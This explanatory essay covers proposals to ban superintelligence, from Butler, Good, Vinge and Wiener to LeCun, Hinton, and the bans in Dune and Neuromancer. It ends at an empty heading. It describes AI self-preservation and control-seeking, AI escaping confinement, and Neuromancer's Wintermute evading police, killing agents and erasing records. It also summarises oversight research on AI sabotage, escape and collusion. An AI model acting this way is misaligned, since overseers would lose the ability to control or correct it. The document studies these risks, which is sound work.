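# Proposals to forbid building minds smarter than humans

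## What is being forbidden, and by what kind of rule

For more than 150 years, people have proposed that nobody should build a machine smarter than its makers. The English novelist Samuel Butler treated the idea satirically in the nineteenth century. Science-fiction writers later imagined societies that live under such a ban, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers not to pursue certain technologies. In 2025 and 2026, the idea appeared in bills in Britain and the United States and in a draft international treaty.

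Superintelligence is now the usual word for what these proposals would forbid, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, though each bill and treaty draft has its own legal definition. Supporters of a ban may still disagree about what counts as superintelligence, how long the ban should last and who should enforce it.

### What "smarter than humans" has meant

People have worried about machines smarter than humans for about as long as electronic computers have existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments on the subject, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Turing did not define such a machine. Later writers kept the definition that another British mathematician, Irving John Good, gave in *Speculations Concerning the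 First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, so a program that could beat every chess champion but could do no other intellectual work would not qualify.

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at all intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good 1964*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, reproduces the whole passage, including Good's remark that hardly anyone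 outside science fiction had made the point.

Good's argument shows that machines could keep improving after humans stop doing the work, but not how far or how fast. If each generation of machines makes a gain half the size of the previous generation's, the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, their sum never passes 2, and improvement levels off. If every gain is at least as large as the last, the sum has no limit, and if each redesign also takes less time than the one before, the whole process could take only months.

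Legislators mostly tighten rules after an accident. But under Good's assumptions about an intelligence explosion, the first breach might be the last that anyone could punish, so a rule would have to stop the builder beforehand. Good did not want such a rule. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. Arguing from an intelligence explosion to a ban requires the further premise that nobody yet knows how to make the machine docile.

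Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, quoted Good's passage at length in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and then distinguished two meanings of "smarter". One, which he called weak superhumanity, is a human-like mind that runs faster. He introduced it in reply to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine such a machine and safely examine its results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. If a master spent one minute on a reply, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out.

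Strong superhumanity requires a different kind of mind, not just a faster one. Vinge illustrated this by asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. If it would not, some minds differ in kind, and a machine's mind might differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's. Vinge conceded that such a mind was hard to describe precisely.

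That vagueness makes a law harder to draft. An inspector can, in principle, measure a machine's speed in operations per second, and a legislator can cap compute, the computing capacity used to train or run AI systems. But there is no unit for measuring a different kind of mind. The drafter has to define it by its abilities, which can be tested only after someone has built it. Legislators who fear strong superhumanity therefore have a reason to restrict precursors, meaning the inputs, abilities or research aims that lead towards superintelligence.

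Vinge also pointed out that AI in the narrow sense is only one of several routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks together with their users might get there, and so might people connected closely enough to their computers or people whose brains biologists had improved. He guessed that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A ban that names only AI systems leaves at least the biological route open. That may be deliberate, but drafters have to decide whether to allow it.

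By December 2026 the question was practical. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked that model third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mathematicians had tried for more than 160 years to prove the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. Within a day, volunteers confirmed that it is correct, using several independent checking programs that the Lean community blog describes in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Models do less well at office work.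 In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models, including the two in the title, on its own everyday tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees. By Good's definition, which requires superiority at everything, no public model is ultraintelligent yet.

### Kinds of rule

People use "ban", "pause" and "regulation" loosely in this debate. The differences are easier to see in house building, where all three are routine. Regulation governs how people build or use something they are allowed to build. Under a building code, for example, a homeowner can add a storey if the walls are thick enough to carry it. A prohibition forbids building the thing at all, as when a council bans all new houses on a flood plain, however sound the design.

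A moratorium is a prohibition meant to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met. For example, a town with an overloaded sewage works might refuse permission for all new houses until it has enlarged the works.

Relinquishment is Joy's word for choosing not to develop a technology, by giving up the pursuit of certain knowledge. A landowner who suspects there is gravel under a meadow does the same by never having the ground surveyed, because a survey would lead to a quarry. This restraint is voluntary, and it starts earlier than a ban on quarries would, because it rules out even the survey.

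A moratorium or licence works as a prohibition if it depends on a condition that nobody knows how to meet, such as a proof of safety. If a law allows superintelligence once its builder has shown that people can control it, a legislator who expects engineers to solve that problem in five years will see a short pause, while a colleague who thinks the problem insoluble will see a permanent ban. Both can vote for the same text without settling their disagreement. A moratorium with only an end date has the opposite weakness, since it expires on that date whether or not anyone has learned anything in the meantime.

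It also matters who enforces a rule. Custom is the lightest form of enforcement. People queue at a bus stop although no official watches them, and someone who pushes in gets only glares. The queue is an unpoliced norm, meaning a rule, written or unwritten, that nobody has the job of monitoring or enforcing. Such norms can last a long time where everyone can see a breach and people gain little by committing one. Neither condition obviously holds for a company training an AI system in a closed data centre.

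A professional code can carry serious penalties, but only for members of the profession. A doctor who gossips about a patient can lose the right to practise, because the profession has a body that hears complaints and strikes members off. That body has no power over a neighbour who gossips about the same patient. A code for AI researchers would likewise constrain only those who value their standing in the profession, and a firm could continue the forbidden work by hiring people from outside it.

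National law applies to everyone in a country, whether or not they agree with it, and police and courts enforce it. But it stops at the border, and computing work can move abroad more easily than most industries.

Governments usually use treaties to make rules that apply beyond their borders. A treaty binds the states that join it, but no world police force enforces it. The postal treaty, under which governments deliver one another's mail, works anyway because every member wants its own letters delivered and soon notices when they are not. A treaty against a weapon or a dangerous machine is harder to keep, because each member may gain by cheating and can hide the cheating. Its members need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the rules.

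A prohibition in any of these four forms can be permanent or temporary. Researchers might observe a moratorium purely by custom, and a treaty might regulate without prohibiting anything.

### Four questions for any ban

Any proposal to forbid superintelligence has to address exactly what it forbids, why, who enforces the ban, and what someone would gain by breaking it.

Drafters risk forbidding too little or too much. A law that forbade only Good's ultraintelligent machine would permit a system that surpassed people at everything except poetry, and a builder could omit that one ability to evade the law. Drafters can close that gap by also forbidding precursors, but the law then starts to prohibit work that nobody objects to. For example, a low enough limit on compute would stop a hospital's drug-discovery project as well as the machine legislators meant to forbid.

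Supporters of a ban have more varied reasons for it than they sometimes notice, and how long the ban should last depends on the reason. Vinge named human extinction as one possible outcome. He also expected mass unemployment on the way there, and a world in which people no longer mattered much. Someone who fears only losing control of the machine can accept a moratorium until engineers know how to control it. But that knowledge would give no reason to lift the ban to people who object to humans becoming second-best, since even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be smarter than humans.

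Enforcement requires an authority and something it can observe. Police can enforce a speed limit because they can see cars on public roads. AI inspectors would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as large buildings, electricity use, purchases of specialised chips and staff testimony. If the essential step turns out to be an idea that fits in a notebook, inspectors would find very little evidence of it.

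Defection means breaking a shared rule for private advantage while others keep it. Suppose a builder who breaks a ban gains G if undetected, but has a chance d of being caught, losing that gain and facing a penalty P. A builder who cares only about private advantage will keep the rule when d × P is greater than (1 − d) × G. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a penalty of just over one ninth of the gain is enough, but if they catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed nine times the gain.

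Punishing violations after the fact works tolerably for tax fraud because courts can still reach the cheat when the fraud is discovered. They might not be able to reach a builder whose machine had set off an intelligence explosion, in which case no penalty would matter. Regulators would have to detect the violation before the machine was finished.

The size of G also depends on what the builder believes. G might exceed any penalty a state could impose if the builder expects the machine to obey, but it is negative if the builder expects the machine to escape and kill everybody. A builder who expects the second outcome needs no penalty to deter them, so persuasion can replace some enforcement, at least among people who are open to it. Vinge doubted that persuasion would be enough. He expected even governments in deadly fear of the outcome to press on, because each advance along the way brings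 a competitive advantage.

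## Butler and Wiener on the servant who outthinks the master

*Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper, contains the oldest argument for a ban. The Press, in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in the colony, wrote it after reading Charles Darwin on evolution and applied the theory to machinery. In 1872 he worked the idea into three chapters of *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines.

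Nearly a century later Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up Butler's warning but gave a different reason for it. Butler had argued that people would come to depend on machines until they could no longer refuse them anything, while Wiener argued that no servant can be both fully intelligent and fully obedient.

### Butler's argument from dependence

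Butler began by observing that machinery had advanced quickly from the lever to the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day, while plants and animals had barely changed. Engineers were also adding devices that let machines regulate themselves, and Butler expected this "self-regulating, self-acting power" to do for machines what intellect had done for people. He concluded that people were building their own successors.

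In the novel, the argument appears in an old treatise that the narrator translates. Its Erewhonian author fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine. He reasons that consciousness once appeared on a planet that had none, so nobody can be sure it will never appear in machines. He adds that machines have come so far in a thousand years that nobody can say what they will become in another twenty million. He therefore wants to destroy the most advanced machines of his day, which he admits are harmless, in what would now be called a ban on precursors.

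In the chapter *The Machines—Continued*, he then considers the objection that machines must always remain inferior, because they exist only to serve and people scrap any machine that stops being useful. He accepts that machines serve, but thinks the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master".

Competition drives the change, because a manufacturer who refuses a better loom loses business to one who buys it. Each owner gains by buying, but together the owners scrap the weaker types of machine and multiply the stronger, as natural selection does with animals. The machines need no ambition, because people do the competing for them.

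Meanwhile people lose the ability to manage without machines, and owners can threaten to scrap a machine only while they can live without it. The author imagines that all machines and tools vanish at once, along with the knowledge of how to make them, and guesses that humanity would be extinct in six weeks. The author compares losing steam power alone to doubling the population without any more food.

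Other objectors say that machines cannot reproduce. The author replies that nobody denies red clover has a reproductive system, though it needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and that people could play the same role for machines.

Butler also made an attractive case for submission. In the letter to the Press, people become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and are better off than before because the machines need them for repairs and treat them kindly. In the novel, those who would accept this future add that the change will be too slow to offend anyone, and that most people will put up with any arrangement that brings cheaper food and clothing. The man who wrote the treatise does not dispute the comforts, and objects only that he cannot bear to think of another kind of being surpassing his descendants.

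It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. He later denied laughing at Darwin and described the chapters as an example of the specious misuse of analogy. The analogy with evolution is the weakest part, since steam engines do not reproduce, but the points about competition and dependence hold without it.

### The ban in *Erewhon*

Butler's letter calls for "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that anyone who objects that this is impossible only proves that people are already slaves. The treatise proposes less, because it argues that people would die without any machines. It calls for stopping all further progress and destroying the inventions of the past three hundred years, although it calls five hundred preferable.

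The Erewhonians settled on a limit of 271 years after several years of wrangling over a type of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, that was popular with washerwomen. They finally ruled it dangerous, and 271 years was just long enough to include it in the ban. A cut-off date is easy to apply, because an official needs to know only when a machine was invented, but as Butler's joke illustrates, a machine's age is a poor guide to its danger. A limit on compute is also easy to apply, and compute is also an imperfect guide to danger, though a better one than age.

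A civil war followed that lasted many years and, by the account the narrator heard, halved the population. The opponents of machinery won, but they had to break their own ban to do it, using the best weapons available and inventing several new ones. Afterwards they burned the engineers' workshops and every book on mechanics. When the narrator arrives some five hundred years after the revolution, scholars collect broken machines as curiosities and no sane person thinks of using them. Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* later gave a similar revolt the name Butlerian Jihad.

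Only one Erewhonian wrote a serious answer to the treatise. He argued that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people can share. On this view, a better machine makes a person stronger, so there is no rival to fear. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that soon after his first article in the Press he published a second, which looked at machines from a different point of view and became several pages of the novel. Those were probably the pages about limbs, which would mean that Butler had argued both sides almost from the start.

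The limb theory fits a spade, because the digger decides where to dig. It fits less well if a machine chooses the spot and the digger cannot tell whether the choice was sensible. The theory's author also classified people by their horsepower and held that only millionaires had a complete set of limbs. This raises a separate worry that the people who own machines might rule others, even if the machines never do.

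### Wiener's slave

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which published a version in its journal *Science* in May 1960. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper report on his warnings, headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

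In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) complained that people dismissed Butler because they assumed that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in. He offered as a counterexample draughts programs that learned from the record of earlier games and could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of playing and training. Wiener noted that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, whereas the new ones did some of the thinking.

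Wiener then compared the machine with a slave. He wrote that slavery is cruel, and that it is also self-contradictory because the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help but does exactly as he is told. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence," he wrote, "do not go together." He gave the example of a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, who must often have directed his owner's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

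Wiener did not spell out why intelligence and subservience conflict, but one can reconstruct a reason. Suppose a Roman master tells his Greek slave to run his estate well. That order does not settle which fields to plant or which debts to collect. If the Roman decides these things himself, he wastes the Greek's intelligence. If he leaves them to the Greek, the Greek is running the estate, and the better the Greek's judgement, the more the Roman loses by interfering.

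Wiener's example is weak as history because he named no actual slave. It can also support the opposite conclusion. The Greek's intelligence gave him influence over the household, and he might choose the crops, but he remained property because Roman law and soldiers backed his owner. People might keep the same control over a smarter machine, provided they had not also given it the courts and the army.

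The argument also has a gap, because a servant could use all his intelligence to work out what his master really wants and then do it. Wiener's discussion suggests that the hard part is telling the servant what the master wants. He recalled the story of the monkey's paw, a talisman whose new owner wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. With a fast machine, people may notice such a mistake too late to intervene, much as a driver may hit a wall before reacting.

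If that is the difficulty, it is an engineering problem that someone might solve, so the contradiction is not absolute. Wiener thought it naive to assume that faster progress was always better. He wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with what the machines could do, but he did not ask for a ban.

### The argument in steps

Neither man set out a complete argument for prohibition, but their points combine into one:

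1. Unless someone stops them, people will improve machines until machines think much better than people do.
2. People cannot reliably supervise a servant who thinks much better than they do.
3. People will come to rely on these machines so heavily that they cannot dismiss them.
4. A servant whom the master can neither supervise nor dismiss has become the master.
5. People should not accept such a master, however kind.
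6. Only a prohibition would prevent this outcome.

It follows that people should forbid such machines.

Even some people who reject the rest accept the forecast about machine intelligence. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Yet in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain.

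LeCun disputes the idea that intelligence leads to power. According to The Decoder, he argued that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that politicians often have staff cleverer than they are, most of whom do not want to replace them. He says the urge to dominate evolved in social animals such as chimpanzees and wolves, and that orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary, lack it. In a 2019 article summarised by Turing Post, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly argued that intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself.

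LeCun's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine will seize power simply because it is clever. It is a weaker answer to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported Hinton's prediction that any smart AI system would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. Both subgoals help with almost any task, so a machine would not need an evolved urge to dominate to acquire them. LeCun replies that engineers will design machines to be like the loyal staff member, but that is an intention, and much depends on whether they can carry it out.

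But none of the six steps depends on a wish to rule. The example of the politician's staff refutes them only if it shows that a superior can stay in charge of someone abler. A superior often can, because there are ways to check the abler person's work. A minister can sack an adviser, ask a rival for a second opinion, and usually find out within a year or two whether the advice was any good. Without those checks, she would be signing whatever the adviser put in front of her. LeCun expects AI systems to work like a staff of research assistants, perhaps better at science than the scientists, and says "we will still be their boss" because people will choose what the systems work on. That choice is a real power, but a government that could not tell a good plan from a bad one would need more than that to stay in charge.

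Hinton does not expect people to remain in charge. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He wants developers to give AI systems maternal instincts, though Entrepreneur noted that he did not know how they could do it technically. He was still making the case in February 2026. TechCentral.ie quoted him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", since people can fire an assistant but not their mother. Its columnist objected that the metaphor is sexist because it relies on the idea that care is feminine.

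Hinton's example of a mother and baby does show that a helpless creature can get what it needs from a far more capable one. But a baby can only get its mother out of bed at night, while she decides where it lives and what it eats. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, which Hinton's humans would never do. A machine mother that nobody can remove closely resembles the kindly master in Butler's letter. Hinton's proposal might prevent extinction, but it would still leave humans with a master, which the treatise argues against.

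### Whether a weaker mind can supervise a stronger one

Researchers can test the claim about supervision directly, at least on a small scale. They call this research scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games that pit an overseer against a system trying to defeat it. They rated the models' general ability on a scale like the one used for chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. When the overseer was rated 400 points lower, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in unmasking a hidden killer, 10.0% in spotting sabotage in computer code and 9.4% in preventing a simulated escape.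 All four rates fell when the supervised system was stronger.

These results come from games played by models from early 2025 or before, and a model that escapes in a story might fail to escape in reality. Even so, they make it hard to assume that a weaker overseer will usually succeed.

Much depends on how the supervision is arranged. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up earlier experiments that compared two ways of advising a weaker judge. Judges made more mistakes when they questioned a single adviser, told to defend the wrong answer half the time, than when they heard two advisers argue for opposite answers. Many of the human judges' mistakes with a single adviser arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Wiener's Roman might therefore have done better with two Greek philosophers who disagreed. This remedy fails if the two collude, a possibility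 that Engels and colleagues raise for advanced AI systems.

According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a 2024 study found that weaker models could judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability was too large. The gap between humans and a superintelligence would presumably be much larger than any in these experiments.

Results on training are more encouraging. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes "near-lossless" training of a stronger model on a weaker model's answers, by learning which answers to trust. Each newly trained model can then teach a stronger successor. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes a method in which the weaker model only criticises the stronger one's attempts and need not know the right answer.

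A weaker mind can help a stronger one improve, as a coach can train a much faster runner. But the runner wants to improve, and the coach can measure progress with a stopwatch. Catching a stronger mind that hides its mistakes is a different task, which the oversight games resemble more closely. On present evidence, people cannot count on supervising systems far more capable than themselves. The methods might improve, however, which is a reason to prefer a moratorium to a permanent ban.

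### Dependence without a hostile machine

Butler's worry about dependence would remain even if the methods improved and every machine meant well. A city might, for example, hand its water supply to a system that manages it better than the engineers did. The engineers retire, and nobody trains replacements because the city no longer needs them. Twenty years later, the mayor still has the legal power to switch the system off, but the taps would run dry within days if she did. When the system recommends a new reservoir, she approves it because nobody on her staff can judge the alternatives.

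The system has never disobeyed her or wanted anything for itself. If the same thing happened in farming, medicine and defence, people would hold all the offices but make few of the decisions. Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist, later described a similar drift in a passage that Bill Joy quoted. LeCun's reply does not address this argument, because a machine with no desire to dominate could still end up making the decisions.

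Still, people can depend on something without being governed by it, as they depend on rain to live. Butler's steam engines took up a great deal of human labour but decided nothing, so calling them masters in 1872 was only a figure of speech. The argument applies to machines whose decisions nobody else can review. Even then, some reliance of this kind is ordinary. Patients cannot judge a surgeon's technique, but they can consult another surgeon who can. The mayor would be better off if a rival system, built by different people, checked the first one's plans.

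People also need not lose the power to dismiss the machine. The city could keep training engineers and run the water supply by hand for one week a year. That costs money, and by Butler's point about competition, a private firm might not spend it when its rivals do not. But a law could make every firm bear the same cost. Such a law would be regulation rather than prohibition, so the claim that only a prohibition would work is the weakest of the six. Someone who defends it has to show that rules on use would fail, perhaps because a superintelligence could talk people out of enforcing them, or because voters would repeal them after getting used to the benefits.

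No experiment can settle whether a kind master would be acceptable. Butler's satire gives most of the good arguments to the people who would accept one, but they still have to explain why the kindness would last. In his letter to the Press, machines look after people because they need human help with maintenance and reproduction. A superintelligence that could repair itself and build its own successors would lack that motive, so its makers would have to supply another, such as the maternal instinct Hinton proposes.

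If the argument succeeds, it favours acting early. Butler's "The Book of the Machines" predicts that a revolt against the machines would cause terrible suffering and that delay would make it worse. A ban imposed before people depend on a machine denies them only benefits they have not yet had, while a later ban takes away things they need to live. But the early period is also when there is least evidence of harm, so legislators would have to ask people to give up cures and cheaper goods based on a forecast.

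## Bans on thinking machines in Dune, Neuromancer and Vinge's novels

In Butler's *Erewhon*, revolutionaries smashed the machines centuries before the story begins, and no sane person wants them back. Later novelists were more interested in how a ban would work while people still had reasons to break it. A novelist who builds a plot around a ban must decide who enforces it, what people could gain by breaking it and what happens afterwards. People who draft laws must make the same decisions, so these novels can serve as rough designs for a ban.

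### The commandment in *Dune*

Frank Herbert set *Dune* (1965) in a feudal empire of the far future. About ten thousand years before the story, a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed computers, thinking machines and conscious robots. It lasted 93 years by the novel's calendar and left a commandment in the empire's scripture, the Orange Catholic Bible: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

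In *Dune*, an old woman of the Bene Gesserit, an order trained in politics and self-control, explains that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but other people who had machines then enslaved them. In a sequel, the emperor Leto II says that the crusade's target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". Herbert feared, much as Butler did, that people would stop deciding things for themselves and that whoever owned the machines would rule. *Dune notes*, a collection of passages from the series with commentary, argues that Herbert did not have in mind machines that tried to exterminate people, and that the murderous machine ruler Omnius belongs to the prequels his son Brian wrote with Kevin J. Anderson.

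The commandment forbids a machine that resembles a human mind, whatever its ability. This wording suits the fear that people will give up their own judgement, because a machine that resembles a wise adviser may well be the one to forbid. In a law against superintelligence, however, it would leave a serious gap. Taken literally, it would outlaw a dull machine that chats like a person and allow a brilliant one that thinks as no person could, which is roughly what Vinge meant by strong superhumanity.

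In Herbert's empire, which has no machine police, the Great Houses, the noble families that rule the planets, enforce the ban. People's revulsion at thinking machines also helps enforce it, even though everyone who saw the crusade is dead. In one sequel, a mechanical fencing partner still carries a "taint of old immorality", and an old Bene Gesserit's hatred of computers affects her opinion of a man who merely thinks like one.

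The commandment is therefore close to a norm that nobody enforces, and it is puzzling that the cynics in the story keep it. The Bene Gesserit manipulate other people's religions and apparently believe in none. *Dune notes* asks why they tolerate such slow methods in their main work, a breeding programme. The Tleilaxu, a rival society of genetic engineers, ignore the taboo on artificial biology but do not build thinking machines either. The commentary finds no reason except prejudice left over from the crusade.

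Another reason may be that they had less to gain from breaking the rule than one would expect. After the crusade, schools trained people to do what machines had done. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, lists three: the Spacing Guild, whose navigators do the mathematics of interstellar travel; the mentats, who calculate and analyse for noble employers; and the Bene Gesserit themselves. One mentat, Piter de Vries, scoffs that even his employer could outperform the old machines, though as a mentat he had an interest in belittling them.

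Substitutes of this kind make defection less attractive. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain from cheating to deter it. But if a mentat already gives a duke nine tenths of a computer's value, the duke would gain only the remaining tenth by cheating, so a penalty of just over nine tenths of the computer's value is enough.

Training people to replace thinking machines works only while they can come close to what a machine would do. Herbert could stipulate that in his fiction. Legislators today would have to offer a different substitute, perhaps specialised AI systems that each do one job well, and these would be less appealing the more a superintelligence was expected to outperform them.

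According to DiTommaso, the ban also halted technology in general, not only computing. There was an index of acceptable machines, the Guild kept higher mathematics to itself, and atomic energy almost disappeared. Rank decided who received good training, and a poor labourer on the desert planet Arrakis would probably never earn the fare to leave. The descendants of the people who had rebelled against machine-owning masters still served masters, who now employed mentats.

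The ban also failed to keep superhuman minds out of the world. The Bene Gesserit spent generations breeding for a man they called the Kwisatz Haderach, who would see the past and the future far more clearly than anyone else. He was born a generation early as Paul Atreides, the hero of *Dune*, who escaped their control and took the throne. The breeding program did not break the commandment, which covers only machines.

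The Ixians, who live by making advanced machinery, tested the rule more directly. According to William's study guide *The Ixians of Ix*, their devices came close to breaking the law, but the Great Houses, which enforced it, never invaded because they gained politically from working with the Ixians. Herbert went further in a sequel, writing that the Ixians made devices "in the image of the mind". Some rulers also had little faith in the rule. Paul's sister Alia, who governs after him, is unhappy with her mentat's limitations and longs for a "compliant machine" instead.

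In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the character Siona has a vision of machines hunting down the last people in their burrows. *Dune notes* connects the vision with Ixian attempts to build hunting devices that could adapt by themselves. On that reading, humanity survives because Leto II arranges for people to scatter beyond anyone's reach and breeds a line of humans whom no seer can find. He prepares for the ban to be broken instead of relying on stricter enforcement.

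### The Turing police in *Neuromancer*

In Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a police force called the Turing Registry, named after Alan Turing, enforces the ban. It operates under international treaties, and its agents carry guns. Brians (2016), in the study guide *William Gibson*, describes their task as keeping computers from "improper levels of intelligence and power".

AI itself is legal in Gibson's world. According to the William Gibson Wiki, some AIs are as intelligent as dogs and are sold as expensive pets, while companies and armed forces use most of the smarter ones. An AI can hold Swiss citizenship while a company owns its hardware and software.

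The Registry forbids AIs to improve themselves. Dixie Flatline, a dead hacker who survives as a recording, explains the rule in a speech that Angry Bear's *Neuromancer* (2025) reproduces. He says AIs can work hard and write cookbooks. But "every AI ever built" has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead," and the Registry will wipe one the nanosecond it starts looking for ways to make itself smarter.

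This rule is more exact than Herbert's because it targets the step that begins Good's intelligence explosion, a machine designing a better machine, and leaves weaker systems legal. The AIs have built-in limits, the shotgun is a backup if those fail, and the police can arrest any humans who help the AIs.

In the plot, Wintermute, an AI belonging to the Tessier-Ashpool family company, tries to get past all of these limits and merge with a second AI called Neuromancer. It needs help because its makers built it so that it can never know the password that would free it, and somebody else has to speak the word at the right moment. It therefore works through a man called Armitage to hire Case, a hacker whose former employers had poisoned his nervous system so that he could no longer work.

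The Registry does well at first. Three agents arrest Case on Freeside, an orbital resort, for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence", and explain how they found him. A back-street clinic in Japan had repaired his nerves with a procedure that apparently came from Wintermute. The clinic's owner then applied for seven basic patents and gained control of three medical research consortiums, which attracted attention. The agents traced Case to America, lost him, and found him again as he left for Istanbul. A company he had robbed checked its stock for them and found that Flatline's recording was missing.

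The agents noticed an invention that its supposed inventor should not have been able to make, and followed the people involved. They did not need to look inside an AI. Real inspectors could watch for the same sign, but it would help only if the builder, or someone the builder had paid, put the results on the market.

The agents' legal position is weaker than their detective work. When Case asks whether they have any jurisdiction on Freeside, one replies that the treaties give them a great deal of flexibility and that they create more where they need it. They want him to testify at the AI's trial in Geneva and threaten to shoot him on the spot if he refuses.

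The agents never reach the ship. As they lead Case across a bridge, a pilotless aircraft kills one agent and sweeps another over the edge, and a gardening robot kills the third. Wintermute later admits responsibility. Flatline expects more agents soon, but Case and his partners break into the company's core within hours. Lady 3Jane, a daughter of the family, gives up the password, and the two AIs merge. The new mind then erases all evidence of the crime from the Registry's records.

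Flatline says the Registry wipes an AI that tries to make itself smarter. The rule failed partly because Wintermute hired people to do the work instead. Flatline also says he cannot see how anyone would tell the AI's own moves from those of its parent company. Banning AIs from seeking such help could close some of this gap, but the police would still have to work out who was behind each order.

The human helpers are also hard to deter. Case wants his career back, and his employers have put sacs of poison in his body to keep him loyal, so he has strong reasons to defy the Registry despite its threats. One of its agents accuses him of having no care for his species, and he does not argue. When he pleads with 3Jane for the password, he admits that he doesn't know what will happen if Wintermute wins, only that it will "change something". A company with a share price to protect is more likely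 than Case to weigh gains against penalties.

The enforcers also worked among machines the AI could use. It turned Freeside's aircraft and robots against them and afterwards rewrote their files. An inspectorate could keep its records on paper and its agents out of places run by a suspect AI. Neither precaution sounds expensive, but an agency that uses computers for everything else might easily neglect both.

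Breaking the ban has surprisingly mild results in Neuromancer. When Case asks the new mind whether it now runs the world, it answers, "Things aren't different. Things are things." It has found another of its kind in old radio transmissions from the Centauri system and talks to it. Gibson ends the story a page or so later, before he would have to describe what a superhuman mind does.

### Why Vinge kept superhuman minds offstage

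In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to work out what technology might do had begun to run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set unimaginable developments millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now placed them in the near future. Even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to belong to minds beyond the human.

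Vinge explained the wall in an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the present, he would understand the modern world within a day or two of explanation, but no explanation would help a goldfish. Novelists who write about life after superintelligence are in the goldfish's position, and so are their readers.

This was a nuisance for Vinge, who liked grand stories about interstellar empires. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that writers had some obvious ways round it, such as inventing a huge disaster that sets technology back, or a restriction on progress that can be adjusted to suit the plot. He said you can often spot such devices in other people's hard science fiction. Either superhuman minds have not appeared, or something forcibly keeps them "offstage", so that the story can still be about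 human-scale characters.

In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge called Charles Stross's *Accelerando* probably the most courageous attempt to do without such a device. The book follows events from about the 2010s to the 2070s, but according to Vinge, Stross said that by the time he reached the 2070s he was no longer seriously claiming to describe a realistic world.

A novelist may therefore include a ban because the story needs one. Vinge called his best-known device, the Zones of Thought, a "magical assumption". He told Norwescon, an American science-fiction convention, that it was "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

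### Four ways of holding the line in Vinge's novels

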